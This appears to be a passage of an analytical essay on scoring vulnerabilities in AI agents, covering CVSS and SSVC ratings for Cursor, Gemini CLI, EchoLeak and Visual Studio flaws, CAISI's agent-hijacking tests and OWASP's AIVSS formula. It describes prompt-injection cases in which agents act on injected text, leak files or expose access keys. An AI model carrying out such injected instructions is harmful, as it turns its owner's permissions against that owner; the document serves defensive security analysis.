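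| Scorer | Attack vector | Attack complexity | Privileges required | User interaction | Scope | Confidentiality | Integrity | Availability | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GitHub | Network | High | Low | None | Changed | High | High | High | 8.6 |
| NVD | Network | Low | None | None | Unchanged | High | High | High | 9.8 |

GitHub and the NVD both chose None for user interaction when scoring CVE-2025-54135, though they disagree about attack complexity, privileges and scope. OpenCVE's *CVE-2025-54135* (2025) lists GitHub's score as 8.6, but the CVSS 3.1 formula gives 8.5 for GitHub's vector. cve.yack.one's *CVE-2025-54135* lists the NVD's vector.

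GitHub and the NVD's score of None for the Cursor flaw is hard to reconcile with Microsoft's score for the Visual Studio flaw. Wiz's *CVE-2025-53773* describes the Visual Studio flaw in similar terms, as exploiting Copilot's ability to change project files without the user's approval. In both products, the agent acted on injected text and nobody approved the result. Microsoft counted starting the assistant as user interaction, while GitHub and the NVD apparently thought the missing approval was enough for None. Under FIRST's definition, a person who doesn't have to approve anything may still have to take part, so None is right for Cursor only if the attack could start without the developer's help.

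### The Gemini CLI flaw

CVE-2026-12537 affected Gemini CLI, Google's coding agent for the command line. The Hacker News (2026) reported it in April with a score of 10.0, two months before it had a CVE. The official record, MITRE's *Unauthenticated Remote Code Execution in Gemini CLI CI/CD Workflows* (2026), includes Google's CVSS 4.0 vector, which sets every base metric to its most severe value. The attack works over a network, has Low complexity and needs no special conditions, privileges or user interaction, and all six impact metrics are High. GitHub's advisory also scores it 10.0, with the most severe value for every metric in CVSS 3.1, according to OSV's *GHSA-wpqr-6v78-jr5g* (2026).

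Corgea's *Gemini CLI* reproduces Google's advisory, which covers two weaknesses. First, in headless mode, where Gemini CLI runs as part of an automated process, it automatically trusted a folder before loading settings from it. When a person was at the keyboard, it asked whether to trust the folder. Second, one mode ignored the owner's detailed limits on which commands the agent could run. Google mentions prompt injection only for the second weakness, and the CVE record describes only the first.

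An attacker could use a malicious settings file to run code before the agent's sandbox had started, without having to manipulate the model, so the 10.0 is not really a score for prompt injection. The case still matters for user interaction because no person was operating the agent. Google's example is an automated process that reviews changes submitted by outsiders, so an outsider could trigger the whole sequence.

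INCIBE's *CVE-2026-12537* (2026), from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, lists a much lower version 3 score of 7.8 for the same flaw, beside the 10.0. Action1's *CVE-2026-12537*, from a company that sells patching software, also gives 7.8, with a Local attack vector and user interaction Required. If the damage is complete but confined to the vulnerable component, those values produce 7.8, the same as Microsoft's vector for Visual Studio.

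Neither page identifies who assigned the score. It was probably the NVD, because OpenCVE's *CVE-2026-12537* (2026) shows a second entry marked "Analyzed" and last modified on 2 July, the same day INCIBE last changed its own entry. Action1's page shows a score of 7.8 at the top and 10.0 in the description, and it recommends installing the patch the same day.

A User Interaction value of Required is difficult to defend here. Google says the impact is limited to headless mode, where no human needs to be present, and FIRST tells scorers to assume the configuration in which the attack works. The scorer may have been thinking of the usual attack on a coding tool, in which a developer downloads and opens a malicious project.

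Local is a more defensible value for the attack vector. FIRST's guidance is to choose Local when another program downloads a file and the vulnerable program then reads it from disk, and an automated process may well fetch the project before Gemini CLI reads it. But FIRST's definition of Local requires the attacker either to have access to the machine or to rely on "another person" to do something there. An agent that picks up the file by itself fits neither case, so the attack vector metric also implicitly assumes that the user is a person.

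### What is an approval worth?

Many agents ask a person for approval before they do something risky. If an attack can't succeed without that approval, User Interaction is Active, because FIRST lists accepting a prompt as an example of that value. Active lowers the severity score, which makes sense if people read the requests and refuse harmful ones, but much less sense if they approve by habit.

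Under FIRST's definition, the User Interaction value does not depend on how often people refuse. If an attack reaches 1,000 people and succeeds against 900 because they approve the harmful action without reading it, the value is the same as if only ten had approved.

A high overall approval rate wouldn't prove that people approve by habit, because most of an agent's requests are harmless and should be approved. If one request in 1,000 were harmful and people refused only the harmful ones, they would still approve 99.9% of requests. The share of harmful requests that people approve is a more useful figure, and a company could measure it by mixing test requests in with the ordinary ones.

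An approval prompt also gives less protection when an attacker can trigger it repeatedly. If a person refuses four harmful requests out of five, and each decision is independent, an attacker who can trigger ten requests will get at least one approval 89% of the time (1 − 0.8¹⁰). Real decisions aren't independent, because some people would become suspicious after a few requests and others would get tired of refusing.

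FIRST gives accepting prompts as an example of Active interaction, which counts against treating reflexive approval as "involuntary" and therefore Passive. Changing the value would make little difference anyway. On a vector like Heartbleed's, Passive scores only 0.2 more than Active, while None scores much more than either. Version 4.0 scores therefore depend much more on whether a human is involved than on how careful that human is.

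An attacker can also change something after a person has approved it. CVE-2025-54136, a second flaw in Cursor, let an attacker replace a harmless tool configuration that a developer had already accepted with a malicious one, without triggering a new prompt (GCVE, 2025). The attacker needed permission to change the shared project or access to the developer's machine.

That earlier approval shouldn't count as Active, because it happened before the attack and the developer had no chance to refuse the malicious version. It is closer to a configuration of the target, which FIRST tells scorers to take as given. User Interaction should then be None or Passive, depending on whether someone still has to open the project.

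Organisations can correct for some of this with the environmental metrics. A company that lets its agents run without approval could change Active to None. A vendor that offers such a mode has good reason to choose None for the base score, which is supposed to describe a reasonable worst case. A company whose staff check each request could then lower its own score.

### The effect on the score

The table shows how switching only the user interaction value between None and Required affects the version 3.1 scores.

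| Flaw | Scorer | Value chosen | Score | Score with the other value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EchoLeak | Microsoft | None | 9.3 | 8.2 |
| EchoLeak | NVD | None | 7.5 | 6.5 |
| Cursor, CVE-2025-54135 | GitHub | None | 8.5 | 8.0 |
| Cursor, CVE-2025-54135 | NVD | None | 9.8 | 8.8 |
| Gemini CLI | GitHub | None | 10.0 | 9.6 |
| Gemini CLI | Probably NVD | Required | 7.8 | 8.4 |
| Visual Studio, CVE-2025-53773 | Microsoft | Required | 7.8 | 8.4 |
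| Visual Studio Code, CVE-2025-64660 | Microsoft | Required | 8.0 | 8.8 |
| Visual Studio Code, CVE-2025-62453 | Microsoft | Required | 5.0 | 5.5 |

The change is between 0.4 and 1.1 points. It lowers the severity band in three of the nine rows, which are both EchoLeak scores and the NVD's score for Cursor.

The largest published disagreements have other causes. EchoLeak's two scores differ by 1.8 points and Cursor's by 1.3, although the scorers agreed on user interaction in both cases. Gemini CLI's scores differ by 2.2 points, but changing only the interaction value lowers the 10.0 to 9.6. Also setting the attack vector to Local lowers it to 8.6, and confining the damage to one component lowers it to 7.8. The scale's upper limit of 10 hides part of the effect, because the formula would otherwise give Gemini CLI about 10.7.

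The choice of User Interaction value can change the score more in version 4.0 than in version 3.1. The NVD's version 3.1 vector for EchoLeak is identical to Heartbleed's. If the two also had the same vector in version 4.0, EchoLeak would score 8.7 with None and 7.1 with Passive, a drop of 1.6 points instead of the 1.0 in version 3.1. The effect is smaller for flaws that do more damage. The Gemini CLI flaw would fall only from 10.0 to 9.4 with Passive.

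EchoLeak's severity score had little practical effect on repairs because Microsoft 365 Copilot, which the record marks as an exclusively hosted service, was fixed centrally by Microsoft. The other products in the table run on customers' machines, where the choice of vector could also affect a US agency's deadline through the Automatable label. CISA set this label to yes for EchoLeak and Gemini CLI, but to no for the Visual Studio flaw (OpenCVE's *CVE-2025-53773*, 2025) and the first Cursor flaw (GCVE, 2025).

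Under the simple rule described earlier, the answer is yes when an attack works over a network and needs neither an account nor a user's help. Applying the rule to the vectors from Microsoft, GitHub and Google gives the same four answers. With the competing vectors, the answer for Cursor would change to yes and the answer for Gemini CLI to no. The Gemini CLI flaw was not in KEV when OpenCVE recorded its status, and CISA says it gives total control. On a machine that outsiders can't reach, an agency that accepted the no could leave the flaw until the next major upgrade instead of repairing it within 60 days.

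## When the vulnerable component is an AI agent

The scorers of EchoLeak and the first Cursor flaw agreed about user interaction but disagreed about how far the damage spread. For Cursor, they also disagreed about what privileges an attacker needs. Both questions are harder to answer for agents because agents act with somebody else's authority.

### The confused deputy

The problem is older than language models. *The Confused Deputy* (Norm Hardy, 1988) describes an incident at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Users could run a compiler and name a file to receive its debugging output. The compiler also collected statistics, so Tymshare gave it permission to write files in its own directory, which also held the billing records. When one user named the billing file as the destination for the debugging output, the compiler used that permission to overwrite the records.

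Hardy considered the compiler's code correct until Tymshare gave the compiler the extra permission. The compiler then had authority from two sources, the user and the company, and no way to specify which one it was using when it opened a file. Hardy's remedy was the capability, a reference that identifies a file and carries the permission to use it. A user without a capability for the billing file could not have passed one to the compiler.

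An email assistant is in much the same position. It has its owner's permission to read mail, search files and send messages, and the same model processes both the owner's requests and emails from strangers. If the model follows instructions in a stranger's email, the stranger can use the owner's permissions.

David C, a technical director at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, thinks language models are worse than ordinary confused deputies. The article *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* calls them "inherently confusable" because a model only predicts the next piece of text and has no built-in distinction between instructions and data. Developers can repair a compiler like Hardy's, but with a model they can only reduce the risk. Capabilities would limit which files the assistant could reach, but the assistant would still hold its owner's capabilities while reading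 the stranger's email.

### Where the vulnerable system ends

Under FIRST's definition, a system has a coherent function and its own security policies. The model alone fits this definition poorly because it doesn't enforce a boundary between trusted and untrusted text. The application around the model fits better because it has accounts, settings and rules about what the agent may do. The tools are harder to place because, unlike the smart speaker's database, a mailbox also serves its owner directly, and a company's file store usually has its own access rules.

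Suppose a stranger's message makes an email assistant send out private emails from the mailbox and private documents from the file store. The attack changes nothing and is as easy to carry out as Heartbleed. One scorer treats the assistant, the mailbox and the file store as a single system. All the leaked data then comes from the vulnerable system, so the CVSS version 4.0 score is 8.7.

Another scorer puts the file store outside the vulnerable system. The emails now leak from the vulnerable system and the documents from a subsequent system, which gives a score of 9.2. If a third scorer puts the mailbox outside as well, all the damage is to subsequent systems and the score is 7.7, even though the attacker gets the same data in each case.

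The third scorer also has to decide whether the attack harmed the assistant itself. An attacker who controls the assistant's actions has arguably destroyed its integrity. Rating that impact High raises the score from 7.7 to 9.2, while rating it Low leaves the score unchanged.

FIRST's definition supports treating the mailbox and file store as outside the vulnerable system, since each has its own policies. But the assistant has to load the private text before it can send it anywhere, so the text leaks from the assistant too. The flaw is therefore best described as having a High confidentiality impact on both the vulnerable and subsequent systems, which gives a score of 9.2 whichever system the emails are counted in.

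Scorers also struggle to separate the vulnerable system from subsequent systems in ordinary software. In a forum post, *Subsequent system impact/changed scope in CVSS calculation for security advisories*, someone who scores flaws in XWiki reported having "a hard time understanding how to fill this part". The post's example is a web application flaw that affects the visitor's browser. A CVSS vector has no field for where the scorer drew the boundary, so readers can't tell whether two scorers disagree about the damage or only about the boundary. A sentence in the advisory describing the boundary would make this clear.

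Scoring is also difficult because owners connect different tools to the same agent. Scorers assume a configuration in which the attack works, but the *User Guide* for version 3.1 excludes unreasonable ones, such as those that switch off security features or that the vendor says never to use. A vendor can apply this rule to an agent by scoring it with the most powerful set of tools the vendor supports. A company that connects only a calendar can then use the environmental metrics to lower its own score.

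### Whose privileges count

The privileges required metric applies to the attacker. Rapid7 (2023) summarises it as the privileges "needed prior to attempted exploit". A stranger who attacks by email needs none, so the value is None even if the assistant can access all the company's files.

The impact metrics should account for the agent's privileges. David C similarly says that the impact of prompt injection is the worst an attacker could do with direct access to the agent's tools.

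Scoring the agent's own privileges as the privileges an attacker needs would wrongly give more powerful agents lower severity scores, even though an attacker gains more by controlling them. On a vector like Heartbleed's, the score would fall from 8.7 to 7.1 for an agent with ordinary rights and to 6.9 for one with an administrator's rights.

If an agent reads only a shared folder that employees can write to, the attacker needs an employee's account, so Privileges Required is Low. The impact should then exclude anything that employee could already do. For example, an injection that makes the agent reveal a document to someone who can already open it has no confidentiality impact.

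David C recommends reducing a model's privileges to those of whoever supplied the information it is processing, a rule that came out of a discussion between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista. An assistant reading a stranger's email would lose access to private files until it had finished with the email. If ordinary code enforced the rule, an injected instruction would gain the attacker nothing, and a flaw with no impact scores 0 in CVSS. The assistant would also be less useful, since it couldn't check its owner's calendar to answer a stranger's request for a meeting.

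### Attacks that work only some of the time

An injected instruction may work in one run and fail in the next. In *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST, describes how it measured this. CAISI used AgentDojo, a set of simulated settings for office work, travel, messaging and banking. In each test, an agent working on a legitimate task came across data containing instructions for a different one. CAISI counted the attack as successful if the agent completed the attacker's task.

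| What CAISI tested | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Strongest attack already in AgentDojo | 11% |
| Strongest new attack, developed for this model | 81% |
| Five injected tasks, one attempt each | 57% on average |
| The same five tasks, 25 attempts each | 80% on average |

The agent ran on an October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, so these rates don't describe current agents. Newer agents are still vulnerable, however. The Next Web's *Anthropic, Google, and Microsoft paid AI agent bug bounties* cites a January 2026 analysis of 78 studies in which every coding agent tested was vulnerable and attacks adapted to their target succeeded more than 85% of the time. Constantin (2026) reports in *AI agent security* that four research teams broke AI agents within ten days in July 2026, all by exploiting the same underlying flaw.

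CAISI's average attack success rate rose from 57% with one attempt to only 80% with 25, because some attacks kept failing. If every attempt at every task had an independent 57% chance of success, at least one of the 25 would almost always succeed, and the average would be close to 100%. An average of 80% could result, for example, if the attacks always succeeded eventually on four of the five tasks and never on the fifth.

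CAISI recommends looking at each task separately for this reason, and because the damage varies so much. The five tasks ranged from sending a harmless email to stealing files and demanding a ransom. Running a malicious program was among the more successful and more dangerous tasks.

CVSS has no metric for probability. Attack complexity is Low if the attacker can expect repeatable success, and an 81% success rate surely qualifies. The 11% rate is the wrong one for that model because FIRST tells scorers to assume an attacker who knows the target well, and such an attacker would use the stronger attack.

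If even the best attack rarely works, a scorer can either set attack requirements to Present, as for a race condition, or treat the model's training against injected instructions as a built-in protection and set attack complexity to High. Neither fits perfectly, since a model's randomness isn't a condition of its deployment and training doesn't block an attack the way a missing encryption key does. The choice hardly matters, though, because both lower the score equally. The larger problem is that either option gives an attack that works one time in ten the same reduction as one that works one time in a thousand.

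SSVC does mention probability in its definition of technical impact. The impact is Total if an exploit gives the attacker full control of the software or reveals all the information on the system. It is Partial if the exploit offers only "an importantly low stochastic opportunity for total control", in the wording that CERT/CC reproduces.

The definition doesn't specify how low the chance must be, or over how many attempts. Repeated attempts can turn a tiny chance into a good one, as with guessing past address space randomisation, so the sensible measure is the chance of success over as many attempts as an attacker could realistically make. Attackers can make many attempts if the agent reads every incoming message and nobody is watching. They can make fewer if the owner monitors the agent, because they will probably have to refine their instructions, and David C notes that failed tool calls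 can reveal the early stages of an attack.

CISA has already labelled prompt injection flaws. One of them, CVE-2024-3303, let an attacker extract the contents of a private issue (a confidential report or discussion) from GitLab, a platform for software development. CISA's labels, as republished by Luxembourg's computer incident response centre, CIRCL, were no known exploitation, not automatable, and Total technical impact. Partial seems to fit the definition better, since a private issue is far from all the information on a GitLab server. For an exposed server and a flaw outside KEV, changing the label to Partial would extend CISA's repair deadline from 14 days to 60.

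### A study of 56 attacks

CVSS may fail to distinguish serious attacks on language models from minor ones if it fits such attacks badly. Mansour Bahar and Wazan tested this in *On the Validity of Traditional Vulnerability Scoring Systems for Adversarial Attacks* (December 2024). They collected 56 attacks, eight of each of seven types. Two of the types were jailbreaks, which get a model to ignore its safety rules, one with access to the model's internals and one without. The others were prompt injection, evading filters, inferring information about training data, copying a model, and poisoning its training.

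They scored each attack with CVSS, DREAD, the OWASP Risk Rating Methodology and SSVC. Three AI systems did the scoring (GPT-4o, Llama 3.2 and Perplexity AI), and the researchers averaged the answers and checked the reasoning. They then measured how much each factor varied across the attacks. For DREAD and OWASP, which use numbers, they divided the standard deviation by the mean. For CVSS and SSVC, which use categories, they used entropy:

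H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

Here pᵢ is the share of attacks that received value i. Entropy is 0 if every attack received the same value. For a metric with two values, entropy reaches its maximum of 1 if each value applies to half the attacks.

The scores varied little between attacks. Factors with general definitions separated the attacks better than those tied to a particular context or a fixed set of values, as in CVSS. Mansour Bahar and Wazan concluded that existing schemes are a poor fit and called for more flexible ones designed for language models.

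One reason for doubt is that AI systems assigned the scores. The researchers checked these systems by having them score nine known CVEs and comparing the results with published values. By a count of the printed values, the systems matched 66 of 68 for CVSS and 27 of 36 for SSVC. The near-perfect CVSS result may partly reflect memory, since Jafarikhah and colleagues found that models could recall published vectors when given the CVE numbers. If the systems also tended to choose middling values for unfamiliar attacks, their scores would look similar even if the attacks differed.

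Low variation also occurs outside language models. About 84% of the ordinary flaws in the set Jafarikhah and colleagues used had Low attack complexity, which gives an entropy of only 0.63.

A more basic objection is that the 56 attacks are techniques, while CVSS is for flaws in particular products. A jailbreak can't be given a single score, any more than password guessing can, because the amount of data it leaks depends on which application the model is in. Scores for flaws in actual agents vary widely, from 5.0 to 10.0 in the previous section, though some of that range comes from scorers disagreeing. The study is therefore good evidence against using these schemes to rank attack techniques, but weak evidence against using them to score a flaw in a specific agent.

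### Does a prompt injection get a CVE?

A flaw usually enters the scoring system when it receives a CVE, and the CVE Program has been slow to decide when a prompt injection qualifies for one. At a meeting in December 2024, a member of the program's board urged it to set limits for AI flaws before outside organisations did (CVE Program, 2024). The following month, its AI working group reported "surprisingly mixed results" from a survey about which AI flaws should receive CVEs (CVE Program, 2025).

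By October 2025, the group had drafted a playbook that covers prompt injection. The CVE Program's *CVE Board Meeting Minutes* (2025) record its view that most problems arise in applications of AI models rather than in the models. The board was still discussing whether to publish the playbook as a white paper or a blog post.

NVIDIA's *Why CVEs Belong in Frameworks and Apps, Not AI Models* gives the fullest argument against assigning CVEs to models. A CVE is for a specific, fixable weakness. Every current model can be manipulated through its input, so a CVE for one model would only restate a known class of attacks and would give users no fix to install. NVIDIA compares the model to a database that answers a malicious query as designed. The fault lies with the application that let the query through. NVIDIA says a model deliberately poisoned in training might be an exception, because it differs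 from other models in a way that users can identify.

This is a good argument against giving CVEs to models, but it doesn't excuse the vendor of an agent. Memory errors are common to many programs, and each one still gets its own CVE. The Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE) is a separate catalogue of weakness types, and it includes prompt injection (CIRCL, *CWE-1427*). A weakness shared by all models belongs in that catalogue, but a product in which it exposes private data can have a CVE. GitLab's flaw has both a CWE classification and a CVE, and its record lists the fixed versions.

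Vendors don't always follow this practice. Aonan Guan showed that attackers could steal access keys through three Anthropic, Google and GitHub agents that work with code on GitHub. The Next Web reports that Anthropic paid Guan $100, GitHub paid $500 and Google paid an undisclosed sum, but none issued a CVE or a public advisory. Anthropic had rated the flaw in its agent 9.4 (Critical) and added a warning to its documentation. People running older versions may never learn of the problem, because vulnerability scanners look for CVEs.

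Vendors usually explain such behaviour as "expected" or a risk of the design, according to ThreatCluster's *AI vendors' response to security flaws*. This is partly true. At a conference in June 2026, OWASP's Ariel Fogel called prompt injection an "unresolved problem" in the architecture of generative AI, according to Poireault's *Prompt Injection Remains Unsolved, OWASP Researcher Warns* (2026). But a vendor that can't repair the model can still remove the agent's access to the keys or stop it from posting them in public. Users need to know about such a change if installing it protects them.

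Severity shouldn't decide whether a flaw gets a CVE either. The CVE Program wants every publicly disclosed flaw that meets its criteria to receive one, however minor, according to the terms of a 2026 pilot for organisations that use advanced AI to find flaws. In the same terms, it advises against a CVE if the flaw matters only in an unsupported installation. For an agent, that would rule out a CVE for an injection that works only because the owner connected tools in a way the vendor doesn't support.

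Giving CVEs to applications takes a lot of work, since one model may power hundreds of agents. According to the CVE Program's *CVE Board Meeting Minutes* (2026), participants in an August 2026 meeting generally agreed to reinforce the rule of one record per vulnerability, even though the number of flaws is growing quickly. If an injection works on a hundred agents because they share a model, and each vendor has to repair its own product, the rule could lead to a hundred CVEs. However, users of each agent would learn from its record which version to install.

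It is harder to say when a vendor has fixed such a flaw. A CVE record normally lists the affected versions, and users assume that later ones are safe. Removing a tool from an agent can make the later version safe, but retraining the model may only make the attack less likely to work. A low success rate can also be misleading. In CAISI's tests, known attacks succeeded against a Claude model 11% of the time, but a new attack succeeded against the same model 81% of the time. A vendor that relies on retraining should therefore still list the new version as affected and publish the success rate of attacks designed against it.

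## AIVSS: adding agent factors to a CVSS score

CVSS has no metric for how much an agent remembers, how freely it acts or how well its owner can trace its decisions. The AI Vulnerability Scoring System (AIVSS) starts from a flaw's CVSS score and raises it according to ten features like these.

### The project and its versions

According to SANS, a security training organisation, Ken Huang, who chairs OWASP's AIVSS project, has said that AIVSS adapts CVSS to deal with "the non-deterministic nature of agentic AI".

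More than 100 people contributed to version 0.5, the first release, according to Huang's *Decoding the Future of AI Security*. OWASP planned to collect comments and then publish version 1.0 "in the near future", but it instead released version 0.8 on 19 March 2026 (Huang, 2026, *OWASP AIVSS Project Announces the Release of v0.8 Scoring System*). Version 0.8 has a new formula and addresses more than 1,000 public comments. It appears to be the latest version as of early December 2026. The project is also drafting a decision table based on SSVC.

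### The ten factors

A factor scores 0 if the agent lacks the feature, 0.5 if the feature is limited and 1 if it is fully present. OWASP defines the levels roughly as follows:

| Factor | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | A human approves every action | Acts alone only in test or non-critical settings | Acts alone in production or critical systems |
| Tools | None, or read-only | Some can make changes, within tight limits | Broad and powerful, such as control of cloud services |
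| Language | Accepts only structured input | Uses natural language to answer questions | Natural language directly drives its plans and tools |
| Context | Ignores its surroundings | Uses narrow signals, such as a user's location | Uses broad signals to make its own decisions |
| Non-determinism | Same input, same result | Results vary within strict limits | Results vary widely, with weak limits |
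| Opacity | Owner can trace every decision | Logs are partial | Owner can't tell why it acted |
| Persistence | No memory | Remembers within a session | Remembers across sessions |
| Identity | One fixed account | Switches accounts in limited ways | Takes on different roles as it runs |
| Multi-agent | Works alone | Works with one or two known agents | Takes part in complex coordination |
| Self-modification | Can't change itself | Can change its own prompts or settings | Can change its tools or control flow, or write and run code |

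The scorer adds the ten values to get a factor sum between 0 and 10. All factors count equally, although OWASP concluded from a survey of its contributors that autonomy, permissions and links to real-world systems matter most.

The non-determinism factor measures how much an agent's behaviour varies, not how often an attack works. An agent whose behaviour varies widely gets a 1, which raises the severity score even if the variation makes an injected instruction fail nine times out of ten. AIVSS therefore doesn't solve the problem of how to score attacks that work only some of the time.

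### The formula and its defaults

Version 0.8 treats the distance between the CVSS score and 10 as room for extra risk, and the agent's features fill part of it:

AARS = (10 − CVSS) × (factor sum ÷ 10) × threat multiplier

AIVSS = (CVSS + AARS) × mitigation factor

Despite its name, the Agentic AI Risk Score (AARS) is the amount added to the CVSS score. OWASP also calls this amount the uplift. The CVSS score must come from version 4.0. The published scores for EchoLeak and the Cursor flaw use version 3.1, so those flaws would have to be rescored first.

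| Multiplier | Values | Default |
|---|---|---|
| Threat multiplier | 1.00 if attackers are using the flaw, 0.97 if a working exploit or detailed walkthrough exists, 0.50 if no exploit is known | 0.97 |
| Mitigation factor | 1.00 for weak or no mitigation, 0.83 for partial, 0.67 for strong | 1.00 |

The threat multiplier is almost the same for a published exploit as for an attack. OWASP's reasons are that prompt injections are often plain language that needs no adapting, and that attackers' agents can quickly turn a rough exploit or a description of a flaw into a working attack. The exploit tests described earlier support the second reason. The difference is much larger in CVSS, where changing Heartbleed's exploit maturity from Attacked to Proof-of-Concept lowers its score by a full point.

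But if agents can work from a description alone, halving the uplift when no exploit is known is hard to justify. Using 0.50 instead of the default multiplier would lower the score of one of OWASP's examples from 7.1 to 4.7.

OWASP's default mitigation factor is for agents with no useful protection, because defences are often incomplete, easy to bypass or untested. Scorers can lower the factor only if they can show that the defences work. The minimum is 0.67 because OWASP judges that no defence can remove all the risk from an agent's unpredictable behaviour. OWASP calls this minimum provisional and plans to adjust it when organisations report how well their defences work.

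### Two worked examples

In the goal-manipulation example, an attacker gradually changes the goal of an online assistant, which then gives inaccurate answers. OWASP gives the flaw a CVSS score of 2.1. The assistant gets 1 for language, context, non-determinism, opacity, persistence and self-modification, 0.5 for autonomy, and 0 for the other factors, for a sum of 6.5.

AARS = (10 − 2.1) × 0.65 × 0.97 = 4.98

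AIVSS = (2.1 + 4.98) × 1.00 = 7.08, which rounds to 7.1

In the tool-misuse example, an attacker gives malicious instructions to an agent that anyone can reach over the internet. The agent, which can generate code and is connected to internal systems, infects those systems. The CVSS score is 9.4 and the factor sum is 9.0.

AARS = (10 − 9.4) × 0.90 × 0.97 = 0.52

AIVSS = (9.4 + 0.52) × 1.00 = 9.92, which rounds to 9.9

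### Scores bunch at the top

OWASP scores one example for each of ten risks, always with the default multipliers:

| Example | CVSS | Factor sum | Uplift | AIVSS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Orchestration: attacker takes over an agent that directs others | 9.4 (Critical) | 9.5 | 0.6 | 10.0 (Critical) |
| Tool misuse | 9.4 (Critical) | 9.0 | 0.5 | 9.9 (Critical) |
| Access control: agent keeps an administrator's credentials | 8.7 (High) | 8.0 | 1.0 | 9.7 (Critical) |
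| Supply chain: a library contains malicious code | 9.3 (Critical) | 6.5 | 0.4 | 9.7 (Critical) |
| Cascading failures: one message disrupts a series of agents | 7.1 (High) | 8.0 | 2.3 | 9.4 (Critical) |
| Identity impersonation: attacker uses a deepfake for extortion | 7.4 (High) | 7.5 | 1.9 | 9.3 (Critical) |
| Critical systems: false data makes an agent cut off a city's water | 6.9 (Medium) | 7.5 | 2.3 | 9.2 (Critical) |
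| Memory manipulation: an insider corrupts an agent's reference data | 5.8 (Medium) | 7.5 | 3.1 | 8.9 (High) |
| Untraceability: agents fail to log their actions | 5.3 (Medium) | 6.5 | 3.0 | 8.3 (High) |
| Goal manipulation | 2.1 (Low) | 6.5 | 5.0 | 7.1 (High) |

CVSS alone spreads the examples over all four severity bands and rates three examples Critical. AIVSS rates seven Critical and the other three High. OWASP tells users to treat scores in the same band as equivalent, so a team following that advice would have two priority levels for these examples instead of four.

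The examples are meant to illustrate serious risks, so high scores aren't surprising. Someone might want an uplift in the water example because Medium is plainly too low for an attack that cuts off a city's water. But CVSS could have captured more of the harm. OWASP's vector records no damage to subsequent systems and leaves out the environmental metrics, which can record danger to people.

The formula causes the bunching. The next table shows flaws with different CVSS scores in the agent from the tool-misuse example, whose factor sum is 9.0.

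| CVSS score | Uplift | AIVSS |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0 | 8.7 | 8.7 (High) |
| 2.1 (Low) | 6.9 | 9.0 (Critical) |
| 5.0 (Medium) | 4.4 | 9.4 (Critical) |
| 8.0 (High) | 1.7 | 9.7 (Critical) |
| 9.4 (Critical) | 0.5 | 9.9 (Critical) |

A flaw that does no damage would score 8.7. Nobody is likely to report such a flaw, but the formula has no exception for it, and OWASP's reporting format allows a CVSS score of 0.

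The uplift from agent factors shrinks as the CVSS score rises, even though OWASP describes an agent's abilities as a "force multiplier" for technical flaws, which suggests they should add most to the worst flaws. In the formula's defence, a scale that stops at 10 has to compress scores near the top, and each flaw in the table moves the same proportion of the way to 10, about 87%. However, this makes the uplift a poor measure of how much the agent's features matter. The supply-chain, untraceability and goal-manipulation examples all have a factor sum of 6.5, but their uplifts are 0.4, 3.0 and 5.0.

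OWASP warns that AIVSS scores only rank flaws, so the step from 5.0 to 6.0 may not equal the step from 9.0 to 10.0. It therefore tells users not to average scores across flaws. Yet the AIVSS formula itself adds and multiplies ordered categories, which critics also objected to in CVSS version 3.1. Reporting only the severity band doesn't avoid the problem, because the same arithmetic determines the band.

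A single factor can change a flaw's severity rating. In the goal-manipulation example, OWASP gives the assistant 1 for self-modification because it updates its own goal. Under OWASP's definitions, an agent that can change only its prompts or settings should get 0.5, which seems to fit better. That would lower the score to 6.7 and the rating to Medium.

### Mitigation can erase the CVSS score

OWASP calls the CVSS score the "baseline risk floor", meaning that the agent's features can only add to it. But the mitigation factor can push the result below that floor because it multiplies the whole score. With strong mitigation, the tool-misuse example falls from 9.9 to 6.6, below its CVSS score of 9.4. Six of the other nine examples would also fall below their CVSS scores.

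A lower score can be reasonable if the defences work, and CVSS also lets an organisation lower its own score. But too much depends on one choice between three labels. Strong mitigation caps the score at 10 × 0.67 = 6.7, which rules out High and Critical ratings, and partial mitigation caps it at 8.3, which rules out Critical. With strong mitigation, all ten examples would be Medium, so a team would have only one level of priority.

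Some defences also count twice. If a company requires a human to approve every action, the agent's autonomy score falls to 0, and the same requirement may help justify a lower mitigation factor.

Applying the mitigation factor only to the uplift would keep the AIVSS score from falling below the CVSS score. It would also fit OWASP's reason for stopping at 0.67, which is about the risk the agent's features add. But the tool-misuse example would then score 9.8 even with strong mitigation, so companies would get almost no credit for protecting agents with serious flaws.

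### Does the score describe the flaw or the agent?

Most of the ten factors describe the agent's design or configuration. If every flaw in an agent has the same factor sum and multipliers, AIVSS ranks them in the same order as CVSS. It can then help a company decide which agent to deal with first, but not which of that agent's flaws to deal with first.

OWASP tells scorers to assess the factors separately for each flaw, but its definitions describe the agent as a whole, and its examples mix the two approaches. In the untraceability example, the language and context factors are 0 because neither contributes to the logging defect. Under the definitions, a 0 for language would mean that the agent accepts only structured input. If the agent took instructions in natural language and used broad context, scoring both factors as 1 would raise the result from 8.3 to 9.2, making the flaw Critical.

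OWASP argues that focusing on the agent helps companies choose the right remedy. When the uplift is much larger than the CVSS score, it advises them to restrict the agent, for example by limiting its tools or shortening its memory, instead of concentrating on patching the flaw. This makes sense for prompt injection, which nobody can fully patch. In the goal-manipulation example, removing the assistant's memory would lower the score from 7.1 to 6.3.

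OWASP says that patching a flaw without restricting the agent "will not materially reduce AIVSS risk". This is less convincing for flaws that developers can repair, because a completely repaired flaw no longer needs a score. For example, the best remedy for missing logs is to fix the logging.

The score is also a poor guide when a flaw is severe, because the autonomy factor barely changes it. If the company in the tool-misuse example required a human to approve every action, it could stop the attack completely. Autonomy would fall from 1 to 0, but the uplift would shrink by only 0.06 and the score would still round to 9.9. Scorers would have to show the improvement through the mitigation factor or by changing the CVSS vector.

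### Attack complexity and user interaction in the examples

Several of the CVSS vectors in OWASP's AIVSS examples don't follow FIRST's definitions. OWASP rates attack complexity High in four of them, mostly because the attack requires knowledge, skill or resources. FIRST bases attack complexity only on protections built into the target and secrets specific to it.

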